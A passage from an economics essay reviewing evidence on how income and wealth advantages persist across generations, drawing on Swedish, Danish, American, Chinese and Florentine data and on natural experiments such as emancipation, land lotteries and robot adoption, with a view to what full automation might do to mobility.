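Occupational class is also a limited measure because it classifies people by their jobs. The upper class in this study consists largely of professionals and managers, and many of their jobs are now among the most exposed to AI. If those jobs disappeared, the children would keep their advantage only if their parents had already turned salary into property. An heir who lives on dividends and has no occupation barely fits into the scheme.

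### How many generations does an advantage last?

*Immobility As Memory*, which applies a related method to American survey data, finds that the influence of a family's occupational class largely disappears within three generations on average. Gregory Clark compares the average status of people who share a distinctive surname across generations. His much higher estimate of persistence, 0.7 to 0.8, implies that a family's influence lasts far longer.

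When Chetty and colleagues averaged incomes by surname in their tax data, they estimated roughly the same mobility as they did from individual families. They suspect that Clark's distinctive surnames partly capture gaps between ethnic groups. Comparing people called Katz, a mostly Jewish name, with people called Washington, a mostly Black one, gives a persistence close to 1. Much of that persistence reflects the gap between Black and white incomes, which had changed very little for decades.

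Del Pizzo and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They imagine incomes that depend half on something parents pass on perfectly and half on luck that isn't passed on. The correlation between parents' and children's incomes is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for grandparents and great-grandparents, rather than the 0.25 and 0.125 most people would expect, because the inherited half never fades. Averaging over everyone with the same surname cancels out the luck, so a surname study would put persistence near 1. Both numbers are right, but the first measures persistence between individuals and the second between surname averages.

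Studies that link real families over several generations find that advantages last longer than the parent–child figure implies. Synthetic dynasties, which apply the parent–child odds repeatedly, therefore understate how long advantages last, as does any other method that multiplies one generation's figure by itself. In the earlier example, persistence was 0.4 for earnings and 0.8 for wealth, and capital accounted for 39% of the differences between families' total incomes, which gives total income a persistence of 0.557. Applying that figure three times to a family with twice the average income puts the great-grandchildren 17% above average. Tracking earnings and capital income separately puts them 24% above average, and about five sixths of that remaining advantage is capital income, even in an economy where most income comes from wages.

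American history counts against Clark's claim that governments make little difference to persistence. Althoff, Brookes Gray and Reichardt (2025, *America's Rise in Human Capital Mobility*) built a linked sample of American families that includes women, whom most historical studies leave out because they compare fathers with sons. Before mass schooling, a mother's education and skills predicted her children's better than anything else they measured. As schools spread between 1850 and 1950, children came to depend less on what their mothers could teach them. Mobility in skills rose sharply, and mobility in income rose too.

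AI tutors might also raise income mobility by giving every child good teaching, though trials of them have so far had mixed results. But schooling raised mobility in that century because employers paid for the skills it taught.

### Sweden's richest fathers

Capital matters most at the very top, which ordinary mobility studies can't cover in detail. Björklund, Roine and Waldenström (2010), in *Intergenerational top income mobility in Sweden*, linked a random 35% of men born in Sweden between 1960 and 1967 to their fathers. They averaged the fathers' incomes over 1974–1979 and the sons' over 1996–2005, when the sons were in their thirties and early forties. They did this for earnings from work and for total income, which adds interest, dividends and profits from selling assets. Their main sample has 108,277 pairs, including 109 fathers in the top 0.1%.

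For all fathers together, the elasticity was 0.26 for total income and 0.17 for earnings, which makes Sweden a mobile country. Inside the top 1% it was much higher:

| Father's position | Elasticity, total income | Elasticity, earnings | Son's IQ score (1–9) | Son's years of schooling | Son's net worth (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 5.1 | 11.8 | 311 |
| 90th–95th percentile | 0.28 | 0.34 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 647 |
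| 95th–99th percentile | 0.24 | 0.19 | 6.5 | 13.8 | 944 |
| 99th–99.9th percentile | 0.61 | 0.56 | 6.7 | 14.4 | 2,575 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.51 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 6,387 |

Within the top 0.1%, if one father had 10% more income than another, his son had about 9.6% more than the other's son. The sons' schooling and their scores on the army's enlistment tests stop rising at that level and dip slightly, while their net worth more than doubles. Björklund and colleagues conclude that inherited wealth is the most likely explanation.

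The study reached this conclusion by elimination, and there are reasons to be careful with it. It measured the sons' wealth in roughly the same years as their income, so some of that wealth may have come from the sons' own success. The fathers would have averaged about 71 in 2005, so many had probably not yet left an estate, and what the sons had received by then may have been gifts or a place in the family firm. Earnings also persist strongly across generations at the top, and the study cites Canadian research that found sons of top earners often work for their fathers' employers.

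The 0.96 estimate is uncertain because it comes from 109 families, and its margin of error runs from about 0.5 to above 1. Adding back sons whose test, schooling or wealth data were missing lowers it to 0.75. Top incomes also rose relative to the median between the two periods, from 5.7 times the median for fathers at the 99.9th percentile to 11.7 times for sons at that percentile. That rise could increase the elasticity even if the sons' ranks were no more secure. Still, every version of the estimate is far above the figure for ordinary families.

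Despite the high elasticity, only 8 of the 109 sons were in the top 0.1% themselves, though chance alone would usually have put none there. Another 21 were in the rest of the top 1%, and 13 were in the bottom quarter of their generation. In the data, no sons from the bottom half of families reached the top 0.1%. Sweden's richest families therefore passed on large advantages on average, but most of their sons still dropped out of the top 0.1%.

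American tax data seem to show the opposite of the Swedish pattern. Below the 90th percentile, each extra dollar of parents' income is associated with 33.5 cents more for the child, but between the 90th and 99th it is associated with only 7.6 cents more. However, the American children were about six years younger when their incomes were measured, and the Swedish elasticity rises only inside the top 1%, which these figures don't cover. Björklund and colleagues couldn't tell whether their result also holds, perhaps more strongly, in countries such as the United States.

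### Everyone in these records could work for pay

All these societies paid most of their people for work, including America from 1850 to 1950, when machines were replacing much labor. Rich men's sons dropped down the ranking partly because other people's children earned their way past them. The American slope of 0.34 describes families who live mainly on pay, and it can't be applied to an economy where few people have any. Sweden's 109 richest fathers may be a better guide to such an economy than ten million American families, but their sons also had to compete with people who could rise through work. No record yet shows how often heirs lose their places when nobody can rise that way.

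## Records of wealth across generations

Income records miss much of what heirs receive, so researchers in a few countries have matched parents' wealth with their children's. The results cast some doubt on the claim that capital passes to heirs more reliably than earning power. The models of family fortunes used a wealth persistence of 0.8 as their main example, but the measured link between parents' and children's wealth is between 0.2 and 0.4 for most families.

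Those models put the persistence of earnings across generations at 0.4. If the figure for wealth is also 0.4, moving income from workers to owners leaves persistence unchanged. A larger capital share would fix families in place only if automation also made wealth more persistent than it is now. Whether automation would do that depends on why children's wealth is so loosely tied to their parents' today.

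### Parents, children and grandparents

*The Correlation of Wealth across Generations* (Charles and Hurst, 2003) used an American survey that has followed the same families since 1968. Among children whose parents were still alive, the elasticity of wealth was 0.37, so parents with ten times the typical wealth had children with about 2.3 times the typical wealth. Income and the kinds of assets families owned accounted for nearly two thirds of the link. Charles and Hurst concluded that American families moved up and down in wealth much more than press accounts suggested.

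*Stability and persistence of intergenerational wealth formation* (Boserup, Kopczuk and Kreiner, 2014) uses Danish tax records to compare the wealth of nearly 1.2 million people aged 21 to 51 with that of their living parents. It ranks each generation by wealth among people of the same age. The rank-rank slope was 0.23. Children of parents at the 10th percentile ranked at the 40th on average, and children of parents at the 90th ranked at the 60th. For income, the slope in the same families was about 0.15.

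Ranks matter even more for wealth than for income, because so many people have no wealth. Close to half of the Danish children had negative registered wealth, partly because the records leave out pensions. Calculating an elasticity meant dropping every pair in which either member had zero or negative wealth, which left a third of the sample.

Adermon, Lindahl and Waldenström (2018), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility and the Role of Inheritance*, started from a 1938 survey of the schoolchildren in one grade in Malmö, Sweden. They copied the parents' wealth and bequests by hand from county archives and traced the families forward to great-grandchildren. The slope was 0.30 between the schoolchildren's wealth and their parents', and 0.39 between the schoolchildren's wealth and their own children's.

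Van Langenhove's *Wealth Mobility in the United States* (2025) extends the analysis of the American survey to 2021 and finds rank slopes of 0.34 to 0.39. The survey misses the very rich, so its average wealth is only 44% of the average in the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances. This has little effect on a measure based on ranks, but it means the figures describe ordinary families rather than the very rich.

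| | Parents and children | Grandparents and grandchildren | What the parent–child figures would predict for grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Van Langenhove) | 0.34–0.39 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Sweden (Adermon and colleagues) | 0.30, then 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Denmark (Boserup and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The last column multiplies one generation's slope by the next generation's. The actual grandparent slope is higher than this product in all three countries, as it is for income. Among Danish children whose parents were equally rich, those with grandparents in the richest fifth ranked nine percentiles above those with grandparents in the poorest fifth. In Sweden the extra effect of grandparents was small and might be zero.

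The two results may differ because the studies measured people at different ages. The Danish grandchildren averaged 23 and their parents 35, an age when many people have less wealth than they will have in middle age. The grandparents' wealth then helps to predict how much the parents will eventually have. The Swedish study is the better guide because it measured all three generations in middle age or later.

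Gregory Clark proposes that families have an underlying status that any one measurement captures only roughly. If this noise weakens both slopes equally, dividing the grandparent slope by the parent–child slope cancels it out. For Sweden that gives 0.17 / 0.34, or about 0.48 (the slopes shown are rounded). A similar correction for Denmark gives 0.65 to 0.80, but it assumes that grandparents never help grandchildren directly, which is doubtful when the grandchildren are in their twenties. The illustrative 0.8 is therefore at the top of the plausible range.

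Wealth is not much more persistent across generations than earnings. The St. Louis Fed's *Which Persists More from Generation to Generation—Income or Wealth?* gives American elasticities of 0.40 for earnings and 0.38 for wealth. The Malmö families had a correlation of 0.34 for wealth and 0.29 for earnings, averaged over two pairs of generations. Wealth is clearly more persistent only in Denmark, at 0.23 compared with about 0.15 for income.

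### Why the number changes as children age

Among the fourth generation of the Malmö families, the slope between parents' and children's wealth was 0.52 for children aged 18 or under and 0.27 for those over 18, whose average age was 26. For the previous generation, measured in their forties, it was 0.39. Adermon and colleagues describe this pattern across ages as a U shape. Ten-year-olds own only what relatives have given them. In their twenties, student loans, whether they find work, and perhaps buying a flat affect their wealth far more than those gifts. By middle age, differences in pay and saving have had time to add up, and by sixty they have probably inherited.

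The deaths of parents show the last step directly. Boserup and colleagues compared Danes whose parents were all alive in 1999, according to how many had died by 2011:

| Parents alive in 2011 | Rank-rank slope |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.23 |
| One | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.39 |

The death of one parent makes little difference, presumably because the widow or widower keeps much of the estate. Only about 18,000 people had lost both parents, and those parents died fairly young, so the group may be unusual in other ways. But a jump of two thirds is hard to explain without bequests. Studies that cover only people with living parents, including Charles and Hurst's, therefore understate how closely children's wealth will eventually follow their parents' wealth.

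Age can also distort comparisons over time, but Van Langenhove finds the same American trend when comparing people at the same ages. At 40 to 44, the slope was 45% higher for people born in the late 1970s than for those born around 1960. That figure relies partly on modelled estimates of wealth before 1984, when the survey did not ask about it, but the recorded figures show the same trend. The Swedish slope also rose, while the Danish slope was the same for both pairs of generations. American wealth was thus becoming more hereditary decades before AI could replace workers, when most families still lived on wages.

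### Gifts, upbringing and genes

A rich couple's daughter may become rich because she inherits money, talent, or the habit of investing part of her pay in shares. Full automation would affect each of these differently, so it helps to know how much each contributes.

Swedish tax officials calculated every heir's portion, so Adermon and colleagues knew what each of the Malmö schoolchildren had inherited and when. They subtracted those inheritances, with interest, from the heirs' later wealth and re-estimated the link between parents' and children's wealth. Bequests and gifts accounted for at least half of that link, and earnings and education together for about a quarter.

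The inherited share of wealth depends on how one values an old inheritance. Suppose a man inherits $100,000 at 35 and owns $250,000 at 65. If the inheritance only kept up with inflation, it makes up 40% of his wealth. If it earned 3% a year above inflation, it would have grown to $243,000, and almost everything he owns is inherited. For the Malmö heirs, counting returns in this way puts the inherited share of all wealth at 27% if the assumed return is −3% and 89% if it is 3%.

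Adoption studies look at the rest of the link. An adopted child gets her genes from one couple and her upbringing, and usually her inheritance, from another. Black, Devereux and colleagues (2020), in *Poor Little Rich Kids?*, used Swedish records that cover both couples. They found that the environment mattered much more than anything before birth, even before the children had inherited. In an earlier draft of the study, as reported in Adam Smith Institute's *Why do rich parents give birth to rich kids?*, the 2,519 adoptees' wealth ranks had a correlation of 0.23 with their adoptive parents' and 0.12 with their biological parents'. Counting bequests raised the first figure to 0.65. For education, biology had the larger part, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Poor Little Rich Kids?*

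Swedish authorities may have matched children with couples who resembled their birth parents, which would make it harder to separate the influence of birth parents from that of adoptive parents. Norway offers a better test because Korean-born infants were assigned to Norwegian couples effectively at random. Andreas Fagereng, Magne Mogstad and Marte Rønning followed these children in *Why Do Wealthy Parents Have Wealthy Children?* (2021) and found that growing up with wealthier parents made them wealthier and changed how they invested. An earlier version of the study, which Adermon and colleagues summarize, covered 2,265 adoptees and found that gifts and inheritances did not explain the link. But the adoptive parents were only in their mid-sixties, so few of the children could have inherited yet.

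Together, the studies suggest that upbringing accounts for much of the link between parents' and children's wealth while the parents are alive, and bequests account for most of it afterwards. According to EconoFact's summary of the Swedish research, family environment probably matters more in less equal countries such as the United States. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because Swedish children get good schools and health care whoever raises them.

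The adoption studies suggest that children learn how to handle money partly at home, which conflicts with part of Trammell and Patel's forecast. Trammell and Patel expect upbringing to stop mattering once nobody works, but they also expect the most patient savers to end up owning nearly everything. If children do learn to handle money at home, an heir's upbringing would still affect whether she kept the fortune.

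### What heirs do with the money

Inheritances tend to make wealth more equal at first. Suppose a nurse with $10,000 in savings inherits $50,000 and a landlord with $5 million inherits $1 million. The landlord inherits 20 times as much, but the ratio between their fortunes falls from 500 to 100.

In *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?* (2023), Arash Nekoei and David Seim used Swedish records to study what happens after people inherit. Inequality fell at first, then rose again within about ten years, because less wealthy heirs ran down their inheritances and the wealthiest kept theirs. If the nurse spends her $50,000 and the landlord keeps his $1 million, the ratio of his wealth to hers ends at 600, higher than before they inherited.

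This probably means that some of the Danish jump after both parents die is temporary, with poor heirs of well-off parents moving up the ranking for a few years and then drifting back. It also means that spending mostly breaks up small fortunes, though people usually think of it as what breaks up dynasties.

### The very top

In Denmark, children's average wealth rank rises steadily with their parents' rank, then much faster at the very top. Moving from the 99th to the 100th percentile of parents raises the children's average rank from 70 to 75, about twenty times the usual slope. Wealth persists more than income at the top. Of children whose parents are in the top 1% by wealth, 18% are in the top 1% themselves, compared with under 5% for income. In the younger, three-generation sample, having grandparents in the top 1% as well doubles a child's chance from 13% to 26%. The children in the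 main sample averaged only 34 and all had living parents, so more of them will presumably reach the top 1% later.

Van Langenhove reaches a different verdict for the United States, that top positions fade faster than bottom ones over three generations:

| | Children still there | Grandchildren still there | By pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the bottom fifth | 33–36% | 24% | 20% |
| Families in the top tenth | 27–33% | 14–18% | 10% |

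Measured against chance, though, the disadvantage of starting at the bottom and the advantage of starting at the top fade by similar proportions. Children from the bottom fifth are 13 to 16 percentage points more likely than chance to stay in it, and grandchildren are 4 points more likely to be in it. For the top fifth, the figures are 17 to 23 points for children and 4 to 8 for grandchildren. About two thirds to three quarters of the advantage or disadvantage is gone by the grandchildren's generation.

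The best-known argument that great fortunes don't last is *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), a reply to Piketty by the investors Robert Arnott and William Bernstein, with Lillian Wu. They found that only 34 of the people on the first *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, published in 1982, were still on the list in 2014.

However, a family that drops off that list may still be rich. The cutoff rose from about $75 million in 1982 to about $1.55 billion in 2014, so a family at the bottom of the first list had to increase its fortune by almost 10% a year, after spending and taxes, to keep its place. At 7% a year, it would have had about $650 million in 2014, too little to stay on the list. Names also disappear when the owner dies and several children share the estate, or when the owner gives the money away. Turnover on the list is therefore a much better measure of how fast founders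 overtake older fortunes than of whether heirs stay rich.

Turnover among the wealthy has also slowed. Van Langenhove cites work by Ricardo Fernholz and Kara Hagler showing that people on the Forbes 400 have become more likely to keep their positions since 1985. In the earliest cohorts of the American survey, people in the wealthiest tenth of their age group in their early thirties had a 30% chance of still being there in their early fifties. In the latest cohorts, the chance was 46%.

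More people still become billionaires by building businesses than by inheriting. The *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2025*, from the bank UBS, counted 287 new billionaires over the year, of whom 196 built businesses and 91 inherited. But the heirs received about $298 billion in total, or $3.3 billion each, while the self-made billionaires were worth about $2 billion each. Inheritance therefore accounted for more than two fifths of the new billionaires' wealth.

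"Self-made" in such counts means that someone built the company, whatever help they started with. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, by Joachim Hubmer, Elin Halvorsen and colleagues, uses Norwegian tax records to examine the wealth gap between the richest 0.1% at age 50 and households in the middle. Higher saving rates explained about a third of the gap, greater wealth at the start of adult life about another third, higher returns a little over a quarter, and earnings about 5%. Around a quarter of the richest had begun adult life in debt and grown rich quickly.

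So pay directly contributes very little even to founders' fortunes. These founders owned private businesses that earned unusually high returns, and Yang and colleagues attribute a good part of that success to genes. In their model, the genes that parents pass on shape the top 0.1% and barely affect the rest of the distribution. This seems to conflict with the adoption studies, but adoption records with a few thousand children contain hardly anyone that rich. Upbringing and bequests could decide whether a dentist's son owns a second home, while inherited talent could matter more in deciding who builds the next giant company.

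### Six centuries in Florence

*Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) covers the longest span of any of these studies. Many surnames from Florence's 1427 census of taxpayers still exist in the city. Barone and Mocetti compared the average wealth of each surname in 1427 with that of its holders in 2011 and found an elasticity of about 0.02. People whose surname was near the top of the wealth ranking in 1427 owned over 10% more in 2011 than people whose surname was near the bottom.

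That advantage is tiny, but on the usual figures there should be almost none. The two dates are about 20 generations apart, and a persistence of 0.39 per generation would leave less than a hundred-millionth of an initial advantage. To leave 0.02, a steady persistence would have to be about 0.82 per generation, close to Clark's estimates and to the earlier illustrative 0.8.

As with Clark's surnames, averaging hides the ups and downs of individual families. A shared surname also doesn't prove descent, and poor families may have left Florence or died out more often than rich ones. I treat 0.82 as a rough upper estimate of the share of a group's advantage that survives each generation. Even at that rate, 98% of the original advantage would have been gone by 2011. No law or custom in Florence stopped old families from falling, and new ones could rise through trade, banking and the professions.

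### What automation would remove

In these records, wealth today is about as hereditary as earnings for most families and considerably more so at the top. Measured persistence is 0.2 to 0.4, far below full persistence. None of the studies separates exactly how much each cause contributes to that gap, but they do show which causes can matter for which families.

For most people, the main source of movement between wealth ranks is saving from pay. Van Langenhove finds that 53% of Americans in their early thirties have less than a year's earnings in wealth, so someone with a good job can save enough to pass most people their age in a few years. Most movement between ranks happens before 40, when fortunes are still small next to wages. Founders are too few to affect a mobility slope for the whole population, but they account for most new names among the very rich. Full automation would end saving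 from pay. If Trammell and Patel are right, it would also end the founding of new companies, so ordinary families and the very rich would both lose their main source of movement.

Families would still spend from their wealth, but the effect would no longer be even roughly the same for everyone. Take two families without wages, each spending $60,000 a year and earning 5% on what they own. The one with $300,000 runs out in about six years, while the one with $30 million adds more than $1.4 million in the first year. Today the first family could go back to work. A public stipend would slow its losses, but unless the stipend covered its living costs, small owners would gradually sell their assets to large ones. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher, which would let more small owners keep their assets.

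Marriage and the division of estates among children would also remain. The Danish and Swedish studies mostly miss the effect of marriage, because they compare parents' wealth with the child's own and leave out the spouse's. In the earlier formula, if nothing else disturbed fortunes and the wealth of the two spouses' parents had a correlation of 0.4, persistence would be 0.7, and a family would lose half its advantage in about two generations. If heirs mostly married heirs and the correlation was 0.8, persistence would be 0.9, and losing half would take six or seven generations. In such an economy, marrying an owner would be one of the few ways for someone without property to acquire it.

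The effect of taxes is harder to judge from these records. A tax that takes a fifth of every estate leaves inheritances in the same order of size. It can still lower the rank-rank slope somewhat today, because heirs' own savings count for more in the ranking. Without wages, most heirs would have few savings, and that effect would largely disappear. Taxes that fall more heavily on larger fortunes, or that fund grants of property to people who have none, could do more to change people's wealth ranks.

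## Natural experiments: sudden changes in wealth and work

Family records show that rich parents tend to have rich children, but not how much of this is due to the money itself and how much to the talent or contacts that made the parents rich.

An event that changes the wealth of some families but not of similar ones can help show how much of the link between parents' wealth and children's earnings is due to the money itself. Suppose children whose parents own an extra $1 million earn $10,000 a year more than other children. If a lottery gives $1 million to parents at random, and their children later earn $2,000 a year more than the losers' children, money explains about a fifth of the link. Lotteries that large are rare, so economists also study wars, revolutions and new machines. Those comparisons work only if the two groups would otherwise have fared alike, which researchers can partly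 check by comparing the groups before the event.

### Slaveholders after emancipation

Enslaved people made up about half of Southern wealth in 1860, although only 21% of white households there owned enslaved people. The Civil War ended slavery, and the government compensated owners only in Washington, D.C. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

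In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) compared white Southern households that had been equally wealthy in 1860. Some had more of their wealth in enslaved people, and others had more in land, livestock or shops. Many slaveholders are hard to trace by name, so the main comparison relies on surnames associated with heavier slaveholding in a particular county.

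Near the top of the wealth distribution, fathers with slaveholding surnames had about 15% less wealth in 1870 than other fathers who had been equally rich before the Civil War. Probably about 80% of the fathers with slaveholding surnames had owned slaves, compared with 40% of the others. If this 40-point difference produced the 15% gap, slaveholders would have lost about 38% relative to equally wealthy people who owned no slaves.

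By 1900 the sons showed no such gap. Inheritances made up about half of wealth then, so if fathers had passed on only money, the sons should have been 5% to 8% behind. The estimates rule out a gap that large for most groups. Among the richest tenth of families, slaveholders' sons were, if anything, ahead. Boys who were under eight when the war approached recovered as well as older ones, so the loss doesn't seem to have damaged their upbringing. In the 2021 published version, Ager and colleagues conclude slightly more cautiously that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and that the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

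The evidence is weaker for the sons than for their fathers, because the census stopped asking about wealth after 1870. Ager and colleagues gave each son the typical 1870 wealth for his occupation and area. An heir with 2,000 acres and a neighbor with 50 could both count as farmers in the same county, so this method could miss a lasting gap in land. The method does detect the fathers' losses in 1870, which is somewhat reassuring.

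Skill at business doesn't seem to explain the recovery. Slaveholders' sons also caught up in towns, where they were often catching up with merchant and manufacturing families. Ager and colleagues think connections are the most likely explanation. The sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, and their wives' families had lost less than their own. One historian found that more than 60% of textile mill owners in North Carolina came from planter and other landed families. Another describes Edward Copelan, whose family lost most of its fortune with emancipation. He left farming, became a clerk, and ended up a successful merchant.

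Most of these families kept their land, because Congress never carried out proposals to divide it among freed people. Southern states also passed laws to stop Black workers from moving to better employers. Emancipation is therefore a test of what happens when an elite loses a large part of its wealth but keeps its land and much of its political power.

Losses did pass to later generations when a whole region fell behind. By 1870, Southern fathers owned at least 50% less than Northerners who had been equally wealthy in 1860. About a quarter of that gap persisted among their sons, and about a tenth among their grandsons. Ager and colleagues attribute this to the weaker Southern economy, not the lost slave wealth. Marrying well within the South did not offset the disadvantage of living there.

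More recently, *Slaveholder ancestry and current net worth* found that members of Congress whose ancestors held 16 or more slaves have about five times the net worth of members without slaveholding ancestors. This doesn't establish that slave wealth itself lasted, because the comparison doesn't start with equally rich families and so can't separate slave wealth from everything else a planter passed on. Members of Congress are also unrepresentative of descendants in general.

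### China's old elite

China's Communist government took land and businesses from their owners in the 1950s, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976 it also attacked educated families and disrupted schooling. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, linked old records to modern surveys and found that people whose grandparents belonged to the elite before the revolution earn 16% more and have 11% more years of schooling than people from other families.

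In an earlier draft, Alesina and colleagues show that the revolutions made people more equal in the short run, but the gap later reopened. They conclude that families passed on knowledge and values, and that networks of relatives survived. Inherited property can't explain much of the gap's return, because the state had taken most of what the grandparents owned.

This comparison is weaker than the American one because the revolution hit the whole elite, leaving no similar group of untouched families to show how far ahead the grandchildren would have been without it. A rough calculation suggests they might have been about as far ahead anyway. If the old elite had three times the typical income and the intergenerational elasticity was 0.4, the upper end of what Becker and Tomes thought likely, their grandchildren would be about 19% ahead after ordinary fading alone. If those assumptions are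 close, two revolutions had little effect on where the grandchildren ended up.

### Winning land and money

Governments have also handed out wealth by chance. In 1832 Georgia held a lottery to give away more than 18,000 parcels of 160 acres, on land it was taking from the Cherokee. Nearly every white man in the state entered. Officials drew names from one drum and slips from another, and most of the slips were blank. Winners didn't have to farm or visit the land, and they could sell their claims at once.

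In *Shocking Behavior*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2016) followed the winners' and losers' families for nearly 50 years. In 1850 the winners were still about $750 richer than the losers, roughly five years' pay for an unskilled laborer. They had slightly more children but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no richer than the losers' sons in 1860 or 1870, and had similar jobs and literacy in 1880. The winners' grandchildren were no more literate and slightly less likely to be in school.

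Yet rich fathers in the same sample tended to have rich sons, with an elasticity of wealth between 0.13 and 0.28. Bleakley and Ferrie infer that this link comes mostly from deeper characteristics that run in families. They also found signs that education paid in Georgia and that poor farmers knew it. One such farmer, Wiley Webb, won a gold-bearing lot in a separate drawing that year and sold it for $10,000. He said he would use the money to educate his children, and a few years later a neighbor reported that he was doing so. Most winners did not use their winnings this way.

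Some winners may have passed the prize on to their children. If a winner had divided the $750 equally among them, each son would have been about $140 richer in 1870, and Bleakley and Ferrie can't firmly rule out a gain of that size. They can rule out that the money grew within the family at much more than 3% a year, so winners didn't turn the prize into a bigger advantage.

Other windfalls have had similarly small effects on schooling. *The Long Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (2024) studies American homesteaders whose land turned out to have oil under it. Their children got no more education than other homesteaders' children, although they were three percentage points more likely to live in a city later. The paper also cites research on American lottery winners, whose children were modestly more likely to go to college.

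The most precise estimates come from Sweden. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) studied players in three lotteries that awarded nearly $1 billion in total. One of the lotteries was run through savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, which about half of all Swedes held. The researchers compared players who had the same chance of winning, and they published their plan for analyzing the players' children before looking at the results.

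Across Swedish families, an extra million kronor (about $140,000) of household income over a child's first ten years is associated with grades 0.26 standard deviations higher at age 15. A lottery prize of the same size changed grades by an estimated −0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.03. Even the top of that range is less than an eighth of the difference associated with income. Winners' sons also did no better on the army's cognitive tests, and may have done slightly worse.

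Cesarini and colleagues limit their conclusion to rich countries with extensive safety nets, where a windfall probably makes less difference. They measured children's grades and health, so their results don't show whether the winners later left their children more property.

### When skills stop paying

Slaveholders' families recovered from a large loss of wealth, and winners of Georgia's land lottery gave their children little lasting advantage. Rich parents therefore seem to have passed on much of their advantage through skills, connections and values, which is evidence against the idea that capital alone creates a hereditary class. The adoption studies are consistent with this view, because children adopted by rich families grow up with those families' contacts and habits.

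These recoveries depended on employers paying for skills, as they did when Copelan became a clerk and still do for the grandchildren of China's old elite. They are therefore weak evidence of how a ruined family would fare after full automation.

Connections might keep their value for longer, since part of what a ruined planter's son got from his in-laws was access to capital. Relatives who still owned machines could support a cousin who had lost his. In the model by Moll and colleagues, how quickly families change places depends on how often fortunes are wiped out, and relatives who rescue each other would make such losses rarer. Networks could then help freeze the class of owners. They would do little for anyone outside it, because people who own nothing have no capital to lend each other.

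Emancipation destroyed property while leaving most skills as valuable as before. Full automation would instead make most skills worthless and leave property intact. No event has yet done that to a whole society, though industrial robots have done something like it to particular occupations.

### Robots and the children of Swedish workers

In *Long-Run Effects of Technological Change* (2022, revised 2025), Heyman and Olsson followed Swedish children who were between 7 and 15 in 1990 and measured their earnings in 2015–2019, when they were 38 on average. They combined two measures to identify which parents robots had affected. The first scores an occupation by how closely its tasks match those described in robot patents, so forklift drivers score high and priests score low. The second is the number of robots each industry added per worker between 1994 and 2004, which was among the highest for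 carmakers.

Heyman and Olsson matched each of 83,379 parents in industries that added many robots with a similar parent in an industry that added few. The two had occupations in the same half of the exposure scale, and were matched on earnings, age, education, sex, and the size and pay level of their employers. In effect, the study compares two forklift drivers with the same pay, one of whom worked in an industry that was about to add many robots.

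Among parents in highly exposed occupations, the rank-rank slope was 0.117 where industries added few robots and 0.147 where they added many. Children of parents at the 90th and 10th percentiles therefore ended up about 9 percentiles apart in the industries that added few robots and about 12 apart in those that added many. Both slopes are lower than usual partly because the study counts mothers' and fathers' earnings separately. For parents in less exposed occupations, the slope did not clearly differ between the two groups of industries.

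Children from poorer families lost the most. The estimates imply that robots lowered the adult rank of a child whose parent was at the 10th percentile by about two percentiles. The loss shrinks to less than one percentile for children of parents at the median and disappears at around the 78th percentile. Children from the poorest quarter of families were 2.4 percentage points less likely to reach the richest quarter, a reduction of about 14.5%.

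The parents' own careers followed the same pattern. Low-paid parents in industries that added many robots had slower earnings growth and were more likely to leave the workforce, take sick leave or claim benefits. Their children got lower grades and were less likely to attend university. Among parents in the top quarter of earnings, those in these industries had faster earnings growth than similar parents elsewhere.

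An industry may buy robots because it is struggling or because it is booming, and either could affect children. Heyman and Olsson therefore repeated the analysis using robot adoption in the same industries in seven other European countries, which Swedish business conditions should hardly affect. The results barely changed. They also replaced robot exposure with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI, which firms hardly used in the 1990s. They found no comparable drop in mobility, as one would expect if robots were the cause.

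The effect is real but small compared with a freeze, which would mean a slope near 1. The amount of automation was also small. Sweden had about one industrial robot per thousand workers in 1994 and nearly four in 2021, and a displaced machine operator could still look for other work. Scaling the estimate up to full automation would be a guess.

In *When Robots Enter the Workplace*, their summary for general readers, Heyman and Olsson attribute most of the harm to lost family resources. This is hard to reconcile with the Swedish lotteries, where extra money did not improve children's grades. Both results could hold if losing money hurts children more than gaining it helps them. Alternatively, a parent's sick leave and lost work may hurt children more than the lost pay does. If lost work itself does the harm, a basic income could protect children's living standards without fully protecting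 their prospects.

### Robots in America, machine tools in Germany, chips in China

American evidence is similar to the Swedish evidence. Berger and Engzell (2022), in *Industrial automation and intergenerational income mobility in the United States*, compared 722 local labor markets and found less upward mobility in places with more exposure to robots. The damage arose during childhood and was clearest for boys from low-income homes. Because the study compares places, it can't show whether the boys who lost out were the sons of displaced workers or of their neighbors. Heyman and Olsson found that a similar comparison of Swedish regions missed large differences between families within each region.

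Heyman and Olsson cite contrasting evidence from Germany, where Arntz, Lipowski and colleagues found that computer-controlled tools improved the wages and job prospects of children with low-income parents. The results may differ because some machines make workers more productive while others replace them. That distinction matters more for forecasting than whether a technology is called automation.

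Only one of these studies deals with AI directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Intergenerational Income Mobility in China* combines a family survey from 2010 to 2022 with each province's imports of high-performance graphics chips. Where imports were higher, parents' income predicted children's income more strongly. Multiplying imports by about 2.7 (one log point) was associated with an increase of about 0.01 in the strength of this link. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in imports would add less than 0.05. The pattern appears only among people born after 1980.

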